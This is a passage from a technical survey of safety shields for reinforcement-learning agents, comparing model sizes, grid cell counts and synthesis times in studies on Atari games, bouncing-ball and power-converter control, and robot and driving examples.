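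The 2022 paper also estimates that computing a shield offline would take days, because there are thousands of decision states and each takes more than 10 seconds on average with a horizon close to 30. The estimate is rough. At 10 seconds each, a computer gets through 8,640 states per day, so the computation would take days only with well over ten thousand decision states or a considerably longer average (own calculation). The estimate also depends heavily on the long horizon. With a horizon of 17 steps, 10,000 states would take less than three hours. The agent in the first experiment needed a horizon of only 15 steps to avoid every collision during training.

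Online shielding can't guarantee that a computation finishes before the snake reaches the crossing, so it suits only tasks in which the agent can wait. It also needs time between decisions. If the agent had to make a decision at every step, there would be almost no time to compute and far more states to consider.

The shield must still be computed after training, because an agent trained with one doesn't learn to be safe by itself. In a 2022 experiment, an agent trained without a shield won 870 of 1,000 unshielded games, while an agent trained with an ordinary shield won 698, because it had never experienced the collisions that would have taught it caution. When they played with a shield, both agents won more than 900 games.

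The Snake results are more convincing than the Pac-Man results in one respect. Snake has only one opponent, so the shield models the whole interaction and doesn't have to combine separate risks. However, nobody has shown how well this approach would work with four opponents.

### Seaquest: two rules about surfacing

In Seaquest, an Atari game from the 1980s, the player steers a submarine, rescues divers and avoids or shoots enemies. The 2017 study that introduced the water tank example also included a shield for this game. The shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and prevented it from surfacing with plenty of oxygen and no divers on board.

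These rules depend on the submarine's depth, the oxygen level and the number of divers collected, not on the enemies, so the shield does nothing to prevent the submarine from being shot. The agent followed both rules and scored no better or worse than without the shield. The study gives neither a state count nor a synthesis time for Seaquest, but the synthesis problem was probably tiny despite the game's complexity.

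That has not changed much since. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) again describes a Seaquest shield that models only oxygen and depth, encoded as yes-or-no variables, but adds a way to repair the shield when the model turns out to be wrong. The researchers changed the game so that oxygen could run out faster than the original model assumed. When it does, the method weakens the assumption to allow either rate and computes a new shield. With less oxygen, the submarine can no longer reach divers at some depths and return in time, so the new shield drops the goal of reaching those divers and keeps the oxygen rule.

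### Other Atari games: looking a few moves ahead

Even a simplified model of most Atari games is hard to build, because their rules exist only as program code. In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2021) used the emulator, the software that runs the games, instead of a model. An Atari state consists of 128 bytes of memory plus some registers and timers. The memory alone has 2^1024 possible contents, or about 10^308 (own calculation), though a game reaches only a tiny fraction of them.

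Before each move, their shield tries possible continuations in the emulator, up to a fixed number of steps. It blocks an action if every continuation breaks the rule. One safe continuation is enough to permit an action because the games are deterministic once started. If no action has a safe continuation, the agent acts as it would without the shield.

With n actions and H steps, there are up to n^H continuations. Atari games have up to 18 actions, so five steps give up to 1.9 million continuations (own calculation). The shield rarely checks that many because it starts with the agent's own plan and tries alternatives only if that plan breaks the rule.

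The researchers wrote 43 safety rules for about 30 games. Some were easy, such as not overheating the gun in the game Assault, and others demanded nearly perfect play. Without a shield, all the trained agents they tested broke 24 of the 43 rules. Looking five steps ahead was enough to enforce all the rules they classed as "shallow", meaning the mistake happens at most ten frames before the violation. But with or without the shield, 26 rules failed in every test game for one of the two agents they shielded, and 21 did for the other.

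The game Bowling shows why, because one rule requires the ball to hit at least one pin, and the throw that decides this happens hundreds of frames before the ball arrives. With 18 actions, looking 100 steps ahead would mean up to 10^125 continuations (own calculation). Computing a winning region on a model would avoid this difficulty, since the computation works backward from a violation to its cause, however long ago that was. But it would require the states of the game, which nobody has.

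Later work replaces the emulator with a world model, a neural network that learns to predict how the game continues. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (2023) uses DreamerV2 as its world model. The shield uses the network to simulate possible futures and switches to a separately trained cautious policy if it predicts a violation. Another network estimates the danger beyond the last simulated step, so the shield can look further ahead without simulating every step. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that an earlier method of this type looks 15 steps ahead and calls that short-sighted.

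State counts do not apply to these methods because a world model has no list of states for an algorithm to work through. The shield samples some possible futures and leaves the rest unchecked. This approach can handle games far too complex for synthesis, but its safety depends on how well the network predicts. The 2023 Atari study gives only probabilistic bounds on how accurately the shield predicts a violation.

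The arcade results therefore refer to quite different things:

| Game | Source | What the computation covered | Steps ahead | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pac-Man | Jansen and colleagues, 2020 | One ghost at a time; models of roughly 10^6 states | 10 | Intel Core i7-4790K, 16 GB |
| Snake | Könighofer and colleagues, 2020 | States reachable around the next crossing; number not reported | 10 to 29 | Intel Core i7-4700MQ, 16 GB |
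| Seaquest | Water tank study, 2017 | Depth, oxygen and divers; number of states not reported | No limit | Intel Core i7-4790K, 16 GB |
| About 30 Atari games | Giacobbe and colleagues, 2021 | Continuations of the current state in the emulator | 5 in the main tests | Not reported |

The largest Pac-Man model solved in one piece in these studies is still the 2025 model by Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall, which has about 100,000 states. That is about one ten-millionth of the 10^12 states reported in 2020. Its horizon is unlimited, so the model also covers traps that take more than ten steps to close.

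## How many grid cells have been used for continuous systems?

Shields for continuous systems have used grids of up to 7.0 million cells, the number Brorholt, Jensen and colleagues (2023) used for a power converter in *Shielded Reinforcement Learning for Hybrid Systems*. A non-exhaustive search of work from 2024 to 2026 found no larger grid. All of these systems have only a few dimensions, because each additional dimension multiplies the number of cells. The number of cells is a poor guide to computing time. Of the four systems with published timings in the 2023 study, the one with the fewest cells took the longest.

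### From a continuous system to a finite game

The main example in the 2023 study is a ball that must never stop bouncing. Its state is two real numbers, the height p and the velocity v, so there are infinitely many states. Every 0.1 seconds, the agent chooses whether to hit the ball downwards. A hit works only if the ball is at least 4 metres above the ground, and each bounce removes a random 3% to 15% of the ball's speed. The agent tries to keep the ball bouncing with as few hits as possible.

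The first step towards a finite game is to divide a bounded part of the state space into cells. With granularity γ and k dimensions, a cell is a box

[i₁γ, (i₁ + 1)γ) × … × [iₖγ, (iₖ + 1)γ),

where i₁ to iₖ are integers. Each interval includes its lower end but not its upper end, so every state belongs to exactly one cell.

The second step finds the transitions between cells. Action a leads from cell C to cell C′ if at least one state in C can end up in C′ at the next decision. The same action often leads to several cells, because the states in a cell drift apart and the bounce is partly random.

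The third step computes the winning region as for a finite model and treats a cell as unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. While the agent runs, the shield looks up the cell containing the current state and permits the actions that lead only to cells in the winning region.

Brorholt and colleagues prove that a shield for the grid also protects the continuous system if no transition is missing from the grid. Any grid adds some impossible runs, because after each move the opponent in the game may continue from any state in the new cell, including states the real ball could not have reached. On a coarse grid, this can leave the agent without a safe action.

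The number of cells also depends on the grid's limits, and a bouncing ball has no natural maximum height. In *Shielded AI for Hybrid Systems*, a thesis on an early version of the method, Brorholt (2022) found suitable limits by experiment and permitted every action outside them. This works for the ball because only a low, slow ball is in danger of stopping. A system that is dangerous at high speeds would need a different rule outside the grid.

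### Every dimension multiplies the number of cells

If the grid has length Lᵢ in dimension i, the number of cells is

N = (L₁/γ) · (L₂/γ) · … · (Lₖ/γ),

apart from rounding at the edges. Halving the granularity doubles each of the k factors, so it multiplies the number of cells by 2ᵏ. The ball has two dimensions, and its grid grew from 900,000 to 3.6 million cells when the granularity went from 0.02 to 0.01. For a car following another car, the grid grew from 190,000 to 1.5 million cells when the granularity went from 1 to 0.5. That is almost exactly eightfold, as one would expect with three dimensions, presumably the distance and the two speeds (own inference).

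Adding dimensions increases the number of cells even more than refining the grid does. With 100 intervals per dimension, two dimensions give 10,000 cells, three give a million, and six give 100⁶ = 10¹². Six dimensions are not unusual, since describing a drone's position and velocity in three-dimensional space takes that many.

In 2023, the fastest computation for the grid with 7.0 million cells took 16 minutes, or about 7,400 cells per second. At that rate, 10¹² cells would take more than four years. Storing one byte per cell would take a terabyte, about 28 times the memory of the computer used in the study (own calculations).

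### Sampling against reachability analysis

Finding the transitions is difficult because every cell contains infinitely many states. For the ball, a formula can express exactly which cells are reachable, but deciding whether such a formula is true can take doubly exponential time. In the 2022 thesis, Brorholt tried to simplify the formula with the mathematics program Maple, which produced intermediate equations hundreds of lines long. For systems whose equations contain sines or cosines, the problem can be undecidable, so no algorithm solves every case.

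Brorholt and colleagues therefore use sampling. They place n evenly spaced points along each dimension of a cell, or nᵏ points for k dimensions. From each point, they simulate the system until the next decision and record the cell it ends in. With n = 4, the ball needs 16 simulations per cell and action. Where the outcome is random, they either sample the random quantity as another dimension or use its worst value, such as the bounce that loses the most speed.

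Sampling can miss a cell that the system reaches only from states between the sampled points. The theorem about grid shields then does not apply, so the evidence for safety has to come from statistical tests.

Reachability analysis avoids this gap. The researchers used JuliaReach, a program that starts from the whole cell and computes a set containing every state the system could reach, and possibly some it could not. The analysis treats random outcomes as free choices of the environment, so a shield built from these sets is provably safe.

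Sampling and reachability analysis each produced a shield for the ball on a grid of 3.6 million cells, using an AMD Ryzen 7 5700X with 33 GiB of memory. Sampling with n = 4 took 19 minutes, while reachability analysis took 41 hours, about 130 times as long. Reachability analysis had to process 7.2 million pairs of cell and action, at an average of 20 milliseconds each (own calculation). It also needed 100 time steps for each 0.1-second period. With 50 steps, it took 24.5 hours, but the resulting shield classified the starting position as unsafe.

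This comparison probably favours reachability analysis because the ball's equations of motion are linear, which makes them relatively easy to analyze. The gap could be wider for nonlinear systems, but the study did not measure it.

Sampling gives up some safety because the model can miss transitions. In one test, the researchers drew 100 million random states of the ball, chose a random action for each, and checked whether the model contained the resulting transition. With three sample points per dimension, it did in over 99% of cases for granularities of 1 or finer. A 120-second episode has 1,200 decisions, so up to about 12 transitions per episode could still be missing (own calculation). Most of them should be harmless, because a missed cell usually lies close to cells that the samples did find. The extra caution built into the grid also absorbs some errors.

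The researchers then let an agent that acted at random play a million episodes under each shield. They chose a random agent because a trained one might avoid danger by itself and hardly test the shield. One shield, which had 900,000 cells and used only two points per dimension, failed this test. No violations occurred with four or more points on the same grid.

For the other systems, the successful tests give 99% confidence that at least 99.9995% of episodes are safe, which still allows up to five unsafe episodes in a million. This figure applies only to the behaviour tested. A trained agent may spend much more time in states that a random agent rarely visits, and the tests could miss a gap there.

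In the 2022 thesis, Brorholt compared two shields for the ball on a grid of 520,000 cells, one based on 16 points per cell and the other on 256. They differed in 88 cells, about one in 6,000, and the 256-point shield was stricter. So using 16 points had missed some transitions, but few of them affected the result.

### Why the oil pump took the longest

The 2023 study also applied sampling to three larger problems. In cruise control, a car follows another as closely as possible without crashing, while either car may brake or accelerate. The DC-DC converter is an industrial circuit that raises 10 volts to 15 and must keep its output within half a volt of the target. The oil pump fills a tank from which a machine draws oil in a pattern that repeats every 20 seconds, with random deviations. The pump must keep the volume within limits and stay off for two seconds after switching off.

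The times below are for the finest grid in each synthesis experiment.

| System | Granularity | Cells | Time with n = 2 | Time with n = 4 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bouncing ball | 0.01 | 3.6 million | 17 min | 19 min | 1.1-fold |
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 1.5 million | 13 min | 36 min | 2.7-fold |
| DC-DC converter | 0.01 | 7.0 million | 16 min | 1 h 19 min | 5-fold |
| Oil pump | 0.1 | 1.1 million | 32 min | 5 h 23 min | 10-fold |

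The oil pump has the fewest cells but took four times as long as the converter, which has more than six times as many cells. Brorholt and colleagues point out that the pump has the most dimensions. The number of samples per cell is nᵏ, where k is the number of dimensions, so with n = 4 it rises from 16 in two dimensions to 64 in three, 256 in four and 1,024 in five. A system with a small grid can therefore still need very many simulations.

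Doubling n multiplies the number of samples by 2ᵏ, where k is the number of sampled dimensions. With three dimensions, that is a factor of eight. The pump's time increased tenfold, so it probably had at least four sampled dimensions (own inference). These may be the oil volume, the position in the 20-second cycle, the time since the pump last switched, and the random deviation in consumption. The ball's time hardly changed because most of it went into work other than simulation.

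Extra dimensions normally add cells too, but the pump's seem to have added few. A random deviation needs samples but no cells, because it isn't part of the state. Halving the granularity increased the pump's grid only about fourfold, from 280,000 to 1.1 million cells, which is the growth expected from refining just two dimensions. The others may have only a few intervals each (own inference).

The computation took about 18 milliseconds per cell for the pump and 0.7 for the converter, a 26-fold difference. The converter's fivefold increase suggests at least three sampled dimensions. If the pump had one or two more, that would explain a factor of 4 or 16, and the rest of the difference may be because each pump simulation took longer (own calculations).

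Much of the five hours may have been unnecessary. The pump's shield with n = 2 took 32 minutes and passed the same test of a million episodes. More samples reduce the chance of missing a transition, but this test could not detect the improvement.

### Grids from 2024 to 2026

Later work has mostly tried to get by with fewer cells. Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Shield Synthesis via State-Space Transformation*, changed the coordinates before laying the grid. They described the ball by its velocity and its mechanical energy instead of velocity and height. For a ball with a mass of one kilogram, the energy is

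E = gp + v²/2,

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. E stays constant while the ball is in free flight. In the original coordinates, the ball's path curves across many cells, and the grid adds impossible continuations at every step. In the new ones, the path runs parallel to the grid lines, so much larger cells are enough. The height remains available as p = (E − v²/2)/g, which the simulation needs to work out whether a hit will succeed.

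The number of cells fell from 520,000 to 650, and synthesis took 1.3 seconds. The paper compares this time with 19 minutes, which is the time for the 2023 grid with 3.6 million cells. At the speed measured in 2023 for the grid with 900,000 cells, 520,000 cells would take a little over a minute. The new coordinates therefore probably made synthesis about 60 times faster, not 900 times as the paper's comparison implies (own estimate). The researchers matched the grids by eye, and neither shield is strictly more permissive than the other.

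The gain depends on finding suitable coordinates. For a satellite that circles among obstacles, switching to angle and radius as coordinates reduced the grid from 176,400 to 27,300 cells and the time from 161 to 10 seconds. For a pole balancing on a cart, the researchers knew of no useful conserved quantity, so they fitted a curve to the boundaries of a rough preliminary shield and used the distance from that curve as a coordinate. This reduced the grid from 900 to 400 cells.

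Leaving out dimensions saved far more cells in the cart example. Its safety rule concerns only the pole, so the shield ignores the cart's position and velocity. With 30 intervals for each of the four quantities, the grid would have had 810,000 cells instead of 900 (own calculation).

The largest grid found in later work has 1.43 million cells and again models the bouncing ball. It comes from *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a synthesis tool. The grid has 1,300 intervals for velocity, 550 for height and two values for whether the ball has stopped. Half of the cells describe a stopped ball and are unsafe from the outset, so only the other 715,000 needed analysis.

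| Year | System | Cells | Synthesis time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Satellite, original and new coordinates | 176,400 and 27,300 | 161 s and 10 s |
| 2024 | Bouncing ball, new coordinates | 650 | 1.3 s |
| 2024 | Cart and pole, original and new coordinates | 900 and 400 | 0.5 s and 0.2 s |
| 2025 | Bouncing ball | 1,430,000 | 218 s |
| 2025 | DC-DC converter | 136,800 | 1,430 s |
| 2025 | Random walk against a time limit | 40,000 | 82 s |
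| 2025 | Water tank | 168 | 0.1 s |

The 2025 converter grid has about one-fiftieth as many cells as the 2023 one, but Uppaal Coshy still took 24 minutes. It simulated every sample point 20 times because the converter's behaviour varies a lot at random. In 2023, the researchers spread samples systematically over the random quantities, which required separate programming for each system. Uppaal Coshy instead draws random outcomes, which works automatically for many kinds of models but can miss rare events.

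The statistical evidence is also weaker than in 2023. The researchers ran 10,000 trials per system and found no violations, so they can say with 99% confidence that the probability of an unsafe run is at most about 0.05%. The paper's summary of the results gives the minimum safety as 99.47%, apparently a misprint for 99.947% (own calculation).

*Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications* (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025) describes shields for a robot that discovers obstacles as it moves. Offline computation took minutes, compared with 41 hours for the ball's safety proof. The grid model includes every transition the robot could make and some it could not, so the shields are safe by construction if the model of the robot and its disturbances is correct. The program represents sets of cells with binary decision diagrams, a compact data structure that can often handle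 many cells at once. The system and the method of computing transitions both differ from those used for the ball, so these times do not show how long the ball would have taken.

Reusing results can also speed up proofs. *Symmetry-based Abstraction Algorithm for Accelerating Symbolic Control Synthesis* (2024) applies this idea to controllers that steer a system to a target past obstacles, but it would also suit shields. A car that turns left moves in the same way wherever it starts, so one reachability computation can serve many cells. A grid with 100 intervals for each of the car's two position coordinates and 100 for its direction has a million cells, but it would need only 100 computations per action, one for each direction (own example). Symmetry therefore reduces the computation needed to find transitions, but not the number of cells.

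All these methods need a model of how the system moves, but Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, estimate the motion from data. They tested a car that must build up momentum to climb a hill, using a grid of 6,000 points (200 positions by 30 velocities), each representing the states closest to it. Their method calculates a lower bound on the probability of staying safe, which it reduces to account for limited data and for the distance between a state and its grid point.

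In theory, this gives a guarantee with a chosen level of confidence, but only for a set of states fixed in advance or checked with fresh data. In the experiment, the researchers set the confidence margin with a tuning parameter, so the theoretical level does not directly apply. With the shield, all 30 training runs with each of two learning algorithms were free of violations, compared with 9 of 30 without it.

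Hashimoto and colleagues restrict their method to systems with few dimensions because the number of grid points grows quickly with dimension. They suggest splitting larger systems into parts with fewer dimensions, or using small cells only near the edge of the safe region.

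## When is an abstraction too coarse for a useful shield?

A grid is too coarse when its cells group together states that need different actions. Synthesis has to find one action that is safe for every state in a cell. If there is none, it treats the whole cell as unsafe, which can make neighbouring cells unsafe too. In mild cases, the shield blocks more actions than necessary. In severe cases, the winning region excludes the agent's starting state, so there is no usable shield, even if staying safe would be easy in reality. In 2023, Brorholt and colleagues encountered the severe case with a power converter, a cruise control, an oil pump and a bouncing ball, on grids of 190,000 to 900,000 cells.

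### How a grid loses safe states

A one-dimensional system is enough to show the failure (own example). An object must stay between −3 and 3 on a line. Its distance from the centre doubles at every step, much as a tilted pole falls faster the further it leans, and the agent can push it by 2 to the left, by 2 to the right or not at all:

x′ = 2x + u, where u is −2, 0 or 2.

In reality, the agent can stay safe forever from any position between −2 and 2. At 2, a push to the left keeps the object at 2. Beyond 2, the same push is too weak. From 2.1, the object moves to 2.2, 2.4, 2.8 and then 3.6, even if the agent pushes left every time.

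The line can also be divided into three cells of width 2. In the right-hand cell, from 1 to 3, a push to the left takes the object from 1.5 to 1, which is safe, but from 2.8 to 3.6, which is off the line. The other two actions are worse, so synthesis removes this cell in the first round, and by symmetry also the left-hand one. From the middle cell, doing nothing can take the object anywhere between −2 and 2, which includes parts of both removed cells, and a push in either direction can take it off the line. Synthesis removes the middle cell in the second round, which leaves the winning region empty.

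Yet in the real system, an object at 0 would stay there forever if the agent did nothing. The grid records only that the object is in the middle cell, so the environment player may continue from 0.9. The next step leads to 1.8, in the right-hand cell, and the environment player may then continue from 2.8.

Other cell widths give quite different results:

| Cell width | Number of cells | Winning region |
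|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | Empty |
| 1.5 | 4 | Empty |
| 1.2 | 5 | −1.8 to 1.8 |
| 1 | 6 | −2 to 2 |
| 0.75 | 8 | −1.5 to 1.5 |

Eight cells do worse than five or six because one of the eight runs from 1.5 to 2.25, across the true boundary at 2. Splitting existing cells never shrinks the winning region, since each new cell lies inside an old one and can lead only to places the old one led to. But a new grid with smaller cells can do worse if its lines fall in the wrong places.

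The environment player gains this kind of freedom at every step, so the error grows with the number of steps. *Agile Temporal Discretization for Symbolic Optimal Control* (2025) illustrates this with a system that starts in one cell and receives the same input for two short steps. On the grid, it can end up in any of 12 cells, three of which touch an obstacle. With a single step of twice the length, it can reach only four cells, none of which touch the obstacle. Longer steps therefore make a grid less conservative, but they also give the agent fewer chances to react, and a method that checks safety only at decision times might miss a collision in between.

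### The failures of 2023

For each grid, Brorholt and colleagues checked whether the winning region contained the initial state. Here n is again the number of sample points per dimension.

| System | Granularity | Cells | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converter | 0.05 | 310,000 | Sampling, n = 2 | Shield found |
| Converter | 0.05 | 310,000 | Sampling, n = 3 and 4 | Initial state unsafe |
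| Converter | 0.02 | 1.7 million | Sampling, n = 2, 3 and 4 | Shield found |
| Cruise control | 1 | 190,000 | Sampling, n = 2 | Initial state unsafe |
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 1.5 million | Sampling, n = 2, 3 and 4 | Shield found |
| Oil pump | 0.2 | 280,000 | Sampling, n = 2 | Initial state unsafe |
| Oil pump | 0.1 | 1.1 million | Sampling, n = 2, 3 and 4 | Shield found |
| Bouncing ball | 0.02 | 900,000 | Reachability analysis | No shield found |
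| Bouncing ball | 0.01 | 3.6 million | Reachability analysis, time step 0.002 | Initial state unsafe |
| Bouncing ball | 0.01 | 3.6 million | Reachability analysis, time step 0.001 | Shield found |

For each of the three systems with sampling, one grid failed and another with four to eight times as many cells succeeded. None of the failed grids was small. The converter's had about 500 times as many cells as the water tank has game states (own calculation).

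### Why poor sampling can hide the failure

At granularity 0.05, the converter seems to have a shield when the researchers use few samples, but not when they use more. Every transition that the samples miss is a move the environment player cannot make, so poor sampling makes the winning region larger than it should be for that grid.

In the one-dimensional example, testing only the midpoint of each of the three wide cells makes all three appear safe, although the winning region on this grid is empty. From 0, doing nothing leads to 0. From 2, a push to the left leads to 2, and from −2, a push to the right leads to −2. The resulting shield is dangerous because it permits a push to the right anywhere in the middle cell. It does so because the push takes the midpoint from 0 to 2, but the same push takes an object at 0.5 to the edge of the line at 3.

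Sampling can miss real transitions, while reachability analysis can add impossible ones, so their results should be interpreted differently (own inference). If the simulator is accurate, every sampled transition is real, so when sampling rules out the initial state, the grid is too coarse and more samples won't help. When sampling does find a shield, it may be only because a transition was missed. A shield found with reachability analysis is proven safe, but a failure to find one may be due to the impossible transitions that the analysis added.

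The converter grid at 0.05 was therefore too coarse, although the result with n = 2 did not show this. The ball grid at 0.02 may have been adequate, because sampling found a shield there even with 16 points per dimension, and that shield passed a million test episodes. Brorholt and colleagues also suggest the analysis may have been too cautious. At 0.01 the failure clearly came from the analysis, because a smaller time step produced a shield on the same grid.

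Testing may not expose the hidden failure. The converter shield with n = 2 also passed its million episodes. Its missing transitions may have mattered mainly for runs that cannot occur. If so, the shield is useful in practice but unproven.

### Changing the coordinates instead of the cell size

A grid can also fail because its lines run across the system's motion. In 2024, Brorholt and colleagues demonstrated this with a point that circles a round obstacle at the origin. The point stays at a constant distance from the origin, so it never hits the obstacle unless it starts there. On a 4 × 4 grid with cells of width 1, however, the winning region is empty. A corner cell contains points at distances from about 1.4 to 2.8 (own calculation), so the environment player can move the point a little closer to the origin at each step until it hits the obstacle.

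Describing the point by its angle and its distance from the centre solves this problem. Each row of cells then covers a fixed range of distances, and the point never leaves its row. Only the cells that overlap the obstacle are unsafe.

In general, a function f translates each original state s into new coordinates f(s), and the grid divides the new space. To find where action a leads from a cell C, the method translates C back, applies the real dynamics δ and translates the result forward again:

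δ_new(C, a) = f(δ(f⁻¹(C), a)).

It then records every cell that this set touches. While the agent runs, the shield translates the current state, looks up its cell and allows the actions listed there.

The safety guarantee carries over because the new game still describes the original system. If the shield permits an action in state s, every real successor of s translates into a cell of the winning region, where the shield again permits at least one action. This holds even if f gives several states the same coordinates, because translating back returns all of them and the game accounts for all their successors. As with any grid, the proof does not cover sampled shields such as those in the experiments.

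In the three 2024 case studies, changing coordinates reduced the grid from 176,400 to 27,300 cells for the satellite, from 520,000 to 650 for the ball, and from 900 to 400 for the cart-pole.

The satellite moves like the circling point but can also steer inwards or outwards, and it must avoid several obstacles. In the original coordinates, the shield marked a large area around the central obstacle as unsafe, although flying straight ahead or outwards is safe there. This happened because the cells are too large relative to the distance the satellite can move outwards in one step. If the grid is square, it has 420 × 420 cells, each about 0.01 units wide. Steering outwards increases the distance from the centre by 1% per step, so at a distance of 0.5 the satellite moves out by 0.005 units, or half a cell, and the environment player can cancel this gain by choosing another point in the new cell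 (own calculation). In the new coordinates, the unsafe area fits the central obstacle tightly.

Uppaal Coshy, the 2025 tool by Brorholt and colleagues, allows a fairer comparison of times for the ball than the 2024 study. It took 5 seconds for 1,300 cells with energy and velocity as coordinates, and 218 seconds with the original grid. The new coordinates were therefore about 44 times faster and used 1,100 times fewer cells (own calculation).

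Some changes of coordinates do not help. When the researchers described the ball by energy and height, the winning region was empty. Energy and height determine the ball's speed but not whether it is rising or falling, so each cell mixes two very different situations.

The cart and pole provide the cleanest comparison, because both grids have 400 cells. In the original coordinates, the pole's angle θ and angular velocity ω, a 20 × 20 grid has an empty winning region. Since the error grows with the number of steps, the researchers stopped the computation after three steps, which left a rough outline of the safe region. They fitted a cubic curve p(θ) through its middle and replaced ω by ω − p(θ). In the new coordinates, a grid of the same size was enough for a shield. The preliminary computation guarantees safety for only three steps, but this does not weaken the shield, because that computation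 was used only to choose the coordinates for the full synthesis.

### Smaller cells and their price

The obvious reply is that someone with an empty winning region should use smaller cells. That did work for all four systems in the 2023 study. But refinement multiplies the number of cells, and the time can grow faster still. In 2025, Corsi and colleagues measured it for a robot with three state variables, on an Intel Core Ultra 7 255U with 32 GB of memory:

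| Cell size (two positions, direction) | Computing transitions | Synthesis |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.30 | 2 min 12 s | 1 min |
| 0.08, 0.08, 0.25 | 4 min 40 s | 2 min 35 s |
| 0.06, 0.06, 0.20 | 9 min 35 s | 9 min 25 s |

From the coarsest to the finest grid, the number of cells grows about fourfold, and so does the time to compute the transitions. Synthesis takes more than nine times as long, probably because the method computes a separate shield for each possible obstacle position. There are 400 such positions on the coarsest grid and about 1,100 on the finest (own calculation).

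Using small cells only where they matter would take less computation. *Lazy Abstraction-Based Control for Safety Specifications* (Hsu, Majumdar and colleagues, 2018) does this with several grids for the same system, each with cells twice as wide as the last. The algorithm tries the coarsest grid first and computes transitions on a finer one only where the coarse grid fails. Coarse cells are allowed to lead into areas that finer cells have shown to be safe. In an earlier version, the coarse cells had to form a safe region by themselves, which limited their use to a small part of the space. In an example with circular motion, the new algorithm used the coarsest cells almost everywhere except near obstacles and ran twice as fast.

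Their converter example, which uses a different model from the 2023 study, shows how much the interplay between grids helps. The finest grid divides the safe area into 640,000 cells, each 0.0005 units wide. With the earlier algorithm, grids of 50 × 50 cells or coarser contributed nothing. Coarse grids remained useful under the new algorithm until there were about six cells per side (own calculations). Hsu and colleagues prove that the combined method keeps at least as many safe states as the finest grid alone, but it may still find none if the finest grid is too coarse.

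Mixed cell sizes were still only a suggestion for future work in the 2026 study by Hashimoto and colleagues.

Refinement is also pointless if the initial state is truly unsafe, and an empty winning region does not show whether that is the case or the abstraction is just too coarse. *An Iterative Abstraction Algorithm for Reactive Correct-by-Construction Controller Synthesis* (2015) therefore sorts states into winning, losing and undecided ones. Smaller cells might help if an initial state is undecided, but no refinement can help if it is losing.

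In the one-dimensional example, the wide cell from 1 to 3 is undecided because a push saves only some of its states. With cells of width 0.5, the one from 2.5 to 3 is definitely losing, because every action leads off the line from every point in it. The cell that starts at 2 stays undecided however narrow it gets, because 2 is safe and the points just above it are not, so a program that kept splitting undecided cells would never finish (own example).

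No grid method can find every shield that exists. Corsi and colleagues point out that the general control problem for nonlinear systems is undecidable, so a method that guarantees safety must sometimes miss a solution. Smaller cells make missing one less likely but cannot rule it out.

### A shield that works but costs reward

An over-restrictive shield is harder to notice than an empty winning region, which leaves the agent with no permitted action. The over-restrictive shield still runs and prevents accidents, and the only sign of a problem may be that the agent collects less reward than it could.

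The one-dimensional example also has such a shield. With cells of width 1.2, the winning region covers 90% of the true one, but in the middle cell the shield permits only doing nothing. At −0.5, it blocks a push to the right, even though the push would move the object to 1, a safe position. With cells of width 1, the shield permits that push (own example).

One way to detect an overly coarse abstraction is to compute a second region that is certainly too large. The true safe region lies between the two, and the gap shows how much of it the grid could be excluding. *Complete Abstractions of Monotone Control Systems* (2026) does this for systems in which a higher starting state always leads to a higher later state. The two regions differ visibly with 20 × 14 cells, but with 280 × 60 cells, 60 times as many, the region the controller can use is almost the same as the true one.

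Brorholt and colleagues (2024) measured the effect on reward. The values appear to be per-episode averages for agents trained in the original coordinates.

| System | Measure | No shield | Original grid | New coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | Reward, higher is better | 1.123 | 0.786 | 1.499 |
| Bouncing ball | Cost of hits, lower is better | 39.897 | 37.607 | 36.593 |
| Cart and pole | Penalty, lower is better | 0.007 | 0.019 | 0.001 |

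The satellite earned 91% more reward with the new coordinates than with the original grid (own calculation). It is rewarded for reaching targets that appear at random places. The original shield closed off a large area around the centre, so some targets were probably out of reach. For the ball, the difference was under 3%.

Permissiveness cannot be the whole explanation, because all three agents also did better with the new shield than with no shield, and a shield only removes options. The researchers note that removing unsafe actions can make learning easier. Chance may also have played a part, since they report one value for each combination, without a spread across training runs.

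A shielded agent can also get stuck, as the simulated robot in the study by Corsi and colleagues sometimes did. They describe this as a known problem with shields and do not attribute it to the grid. Their shield treats everything beyond the robot's field of view as unsafe, which would restrict the robot on any grid.

Smaller cells also don't help when a shield is too restrictive because it tolerates no risk. Heck and colleagues point out that such a shield may block most actions even in a finite model.

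## What sizes are reported for traffic, driving and robots?

The largest discrete models for traffic and driving are a road junction from 2020, with about 1.8 million states, and two cars at a crossing from 2023, with 1.1 million. We calculated both figures from the variables listed in the papers, which don't give the number of states. Researchers have also built shields for robots with up to 30 continuous sensor inputs. These shields have no state count because they use a solver that works on formulas instead of enumerating states.

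### A driving track reduced to one signal

In the driving example by Alshiekh and colleagues, the car moves 3 pixels and turns at most 7.5 degrees per step on a 480 × 480 pixel field. The agent receives the car's two coordinates and the cosine and sine of its heading. A grid with one cell for every combination of pixel and 7.5-degree heading would have 11 million cells (own calculation), more than the largest grid in the studies of continuous systems.

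The shield took two seconds to synthesize and receives only the 60-pixel wall signal. If that signal is one yes-or-no value for each of four sides, the input has at most 16 possible combinations (own estimate). The paper gives no state count.

Such a small model works only if the warning comes early enough. At 3 pixels and 7.5 degrees per step, the car's tightest circle has a radius of about 23 pixels, which is the distance it needs to turn parallel to a wall straight ahead. A warning at 60 pixels leaves ample room, but one at 20 pixels would come too late. If the real car could turn by only 2.5 degrees per step, it would need 69 pixels, so a shield with a 60-pixel warning would fail even though its synthesis had succeeded (own calculations, treating the car as a point).

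In the experiment, the shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. Alshiekh and colleagues say the main downside of their approach is that it requires an approximate model of which actions are unsafe.

### Traffic lights and the length of the queues

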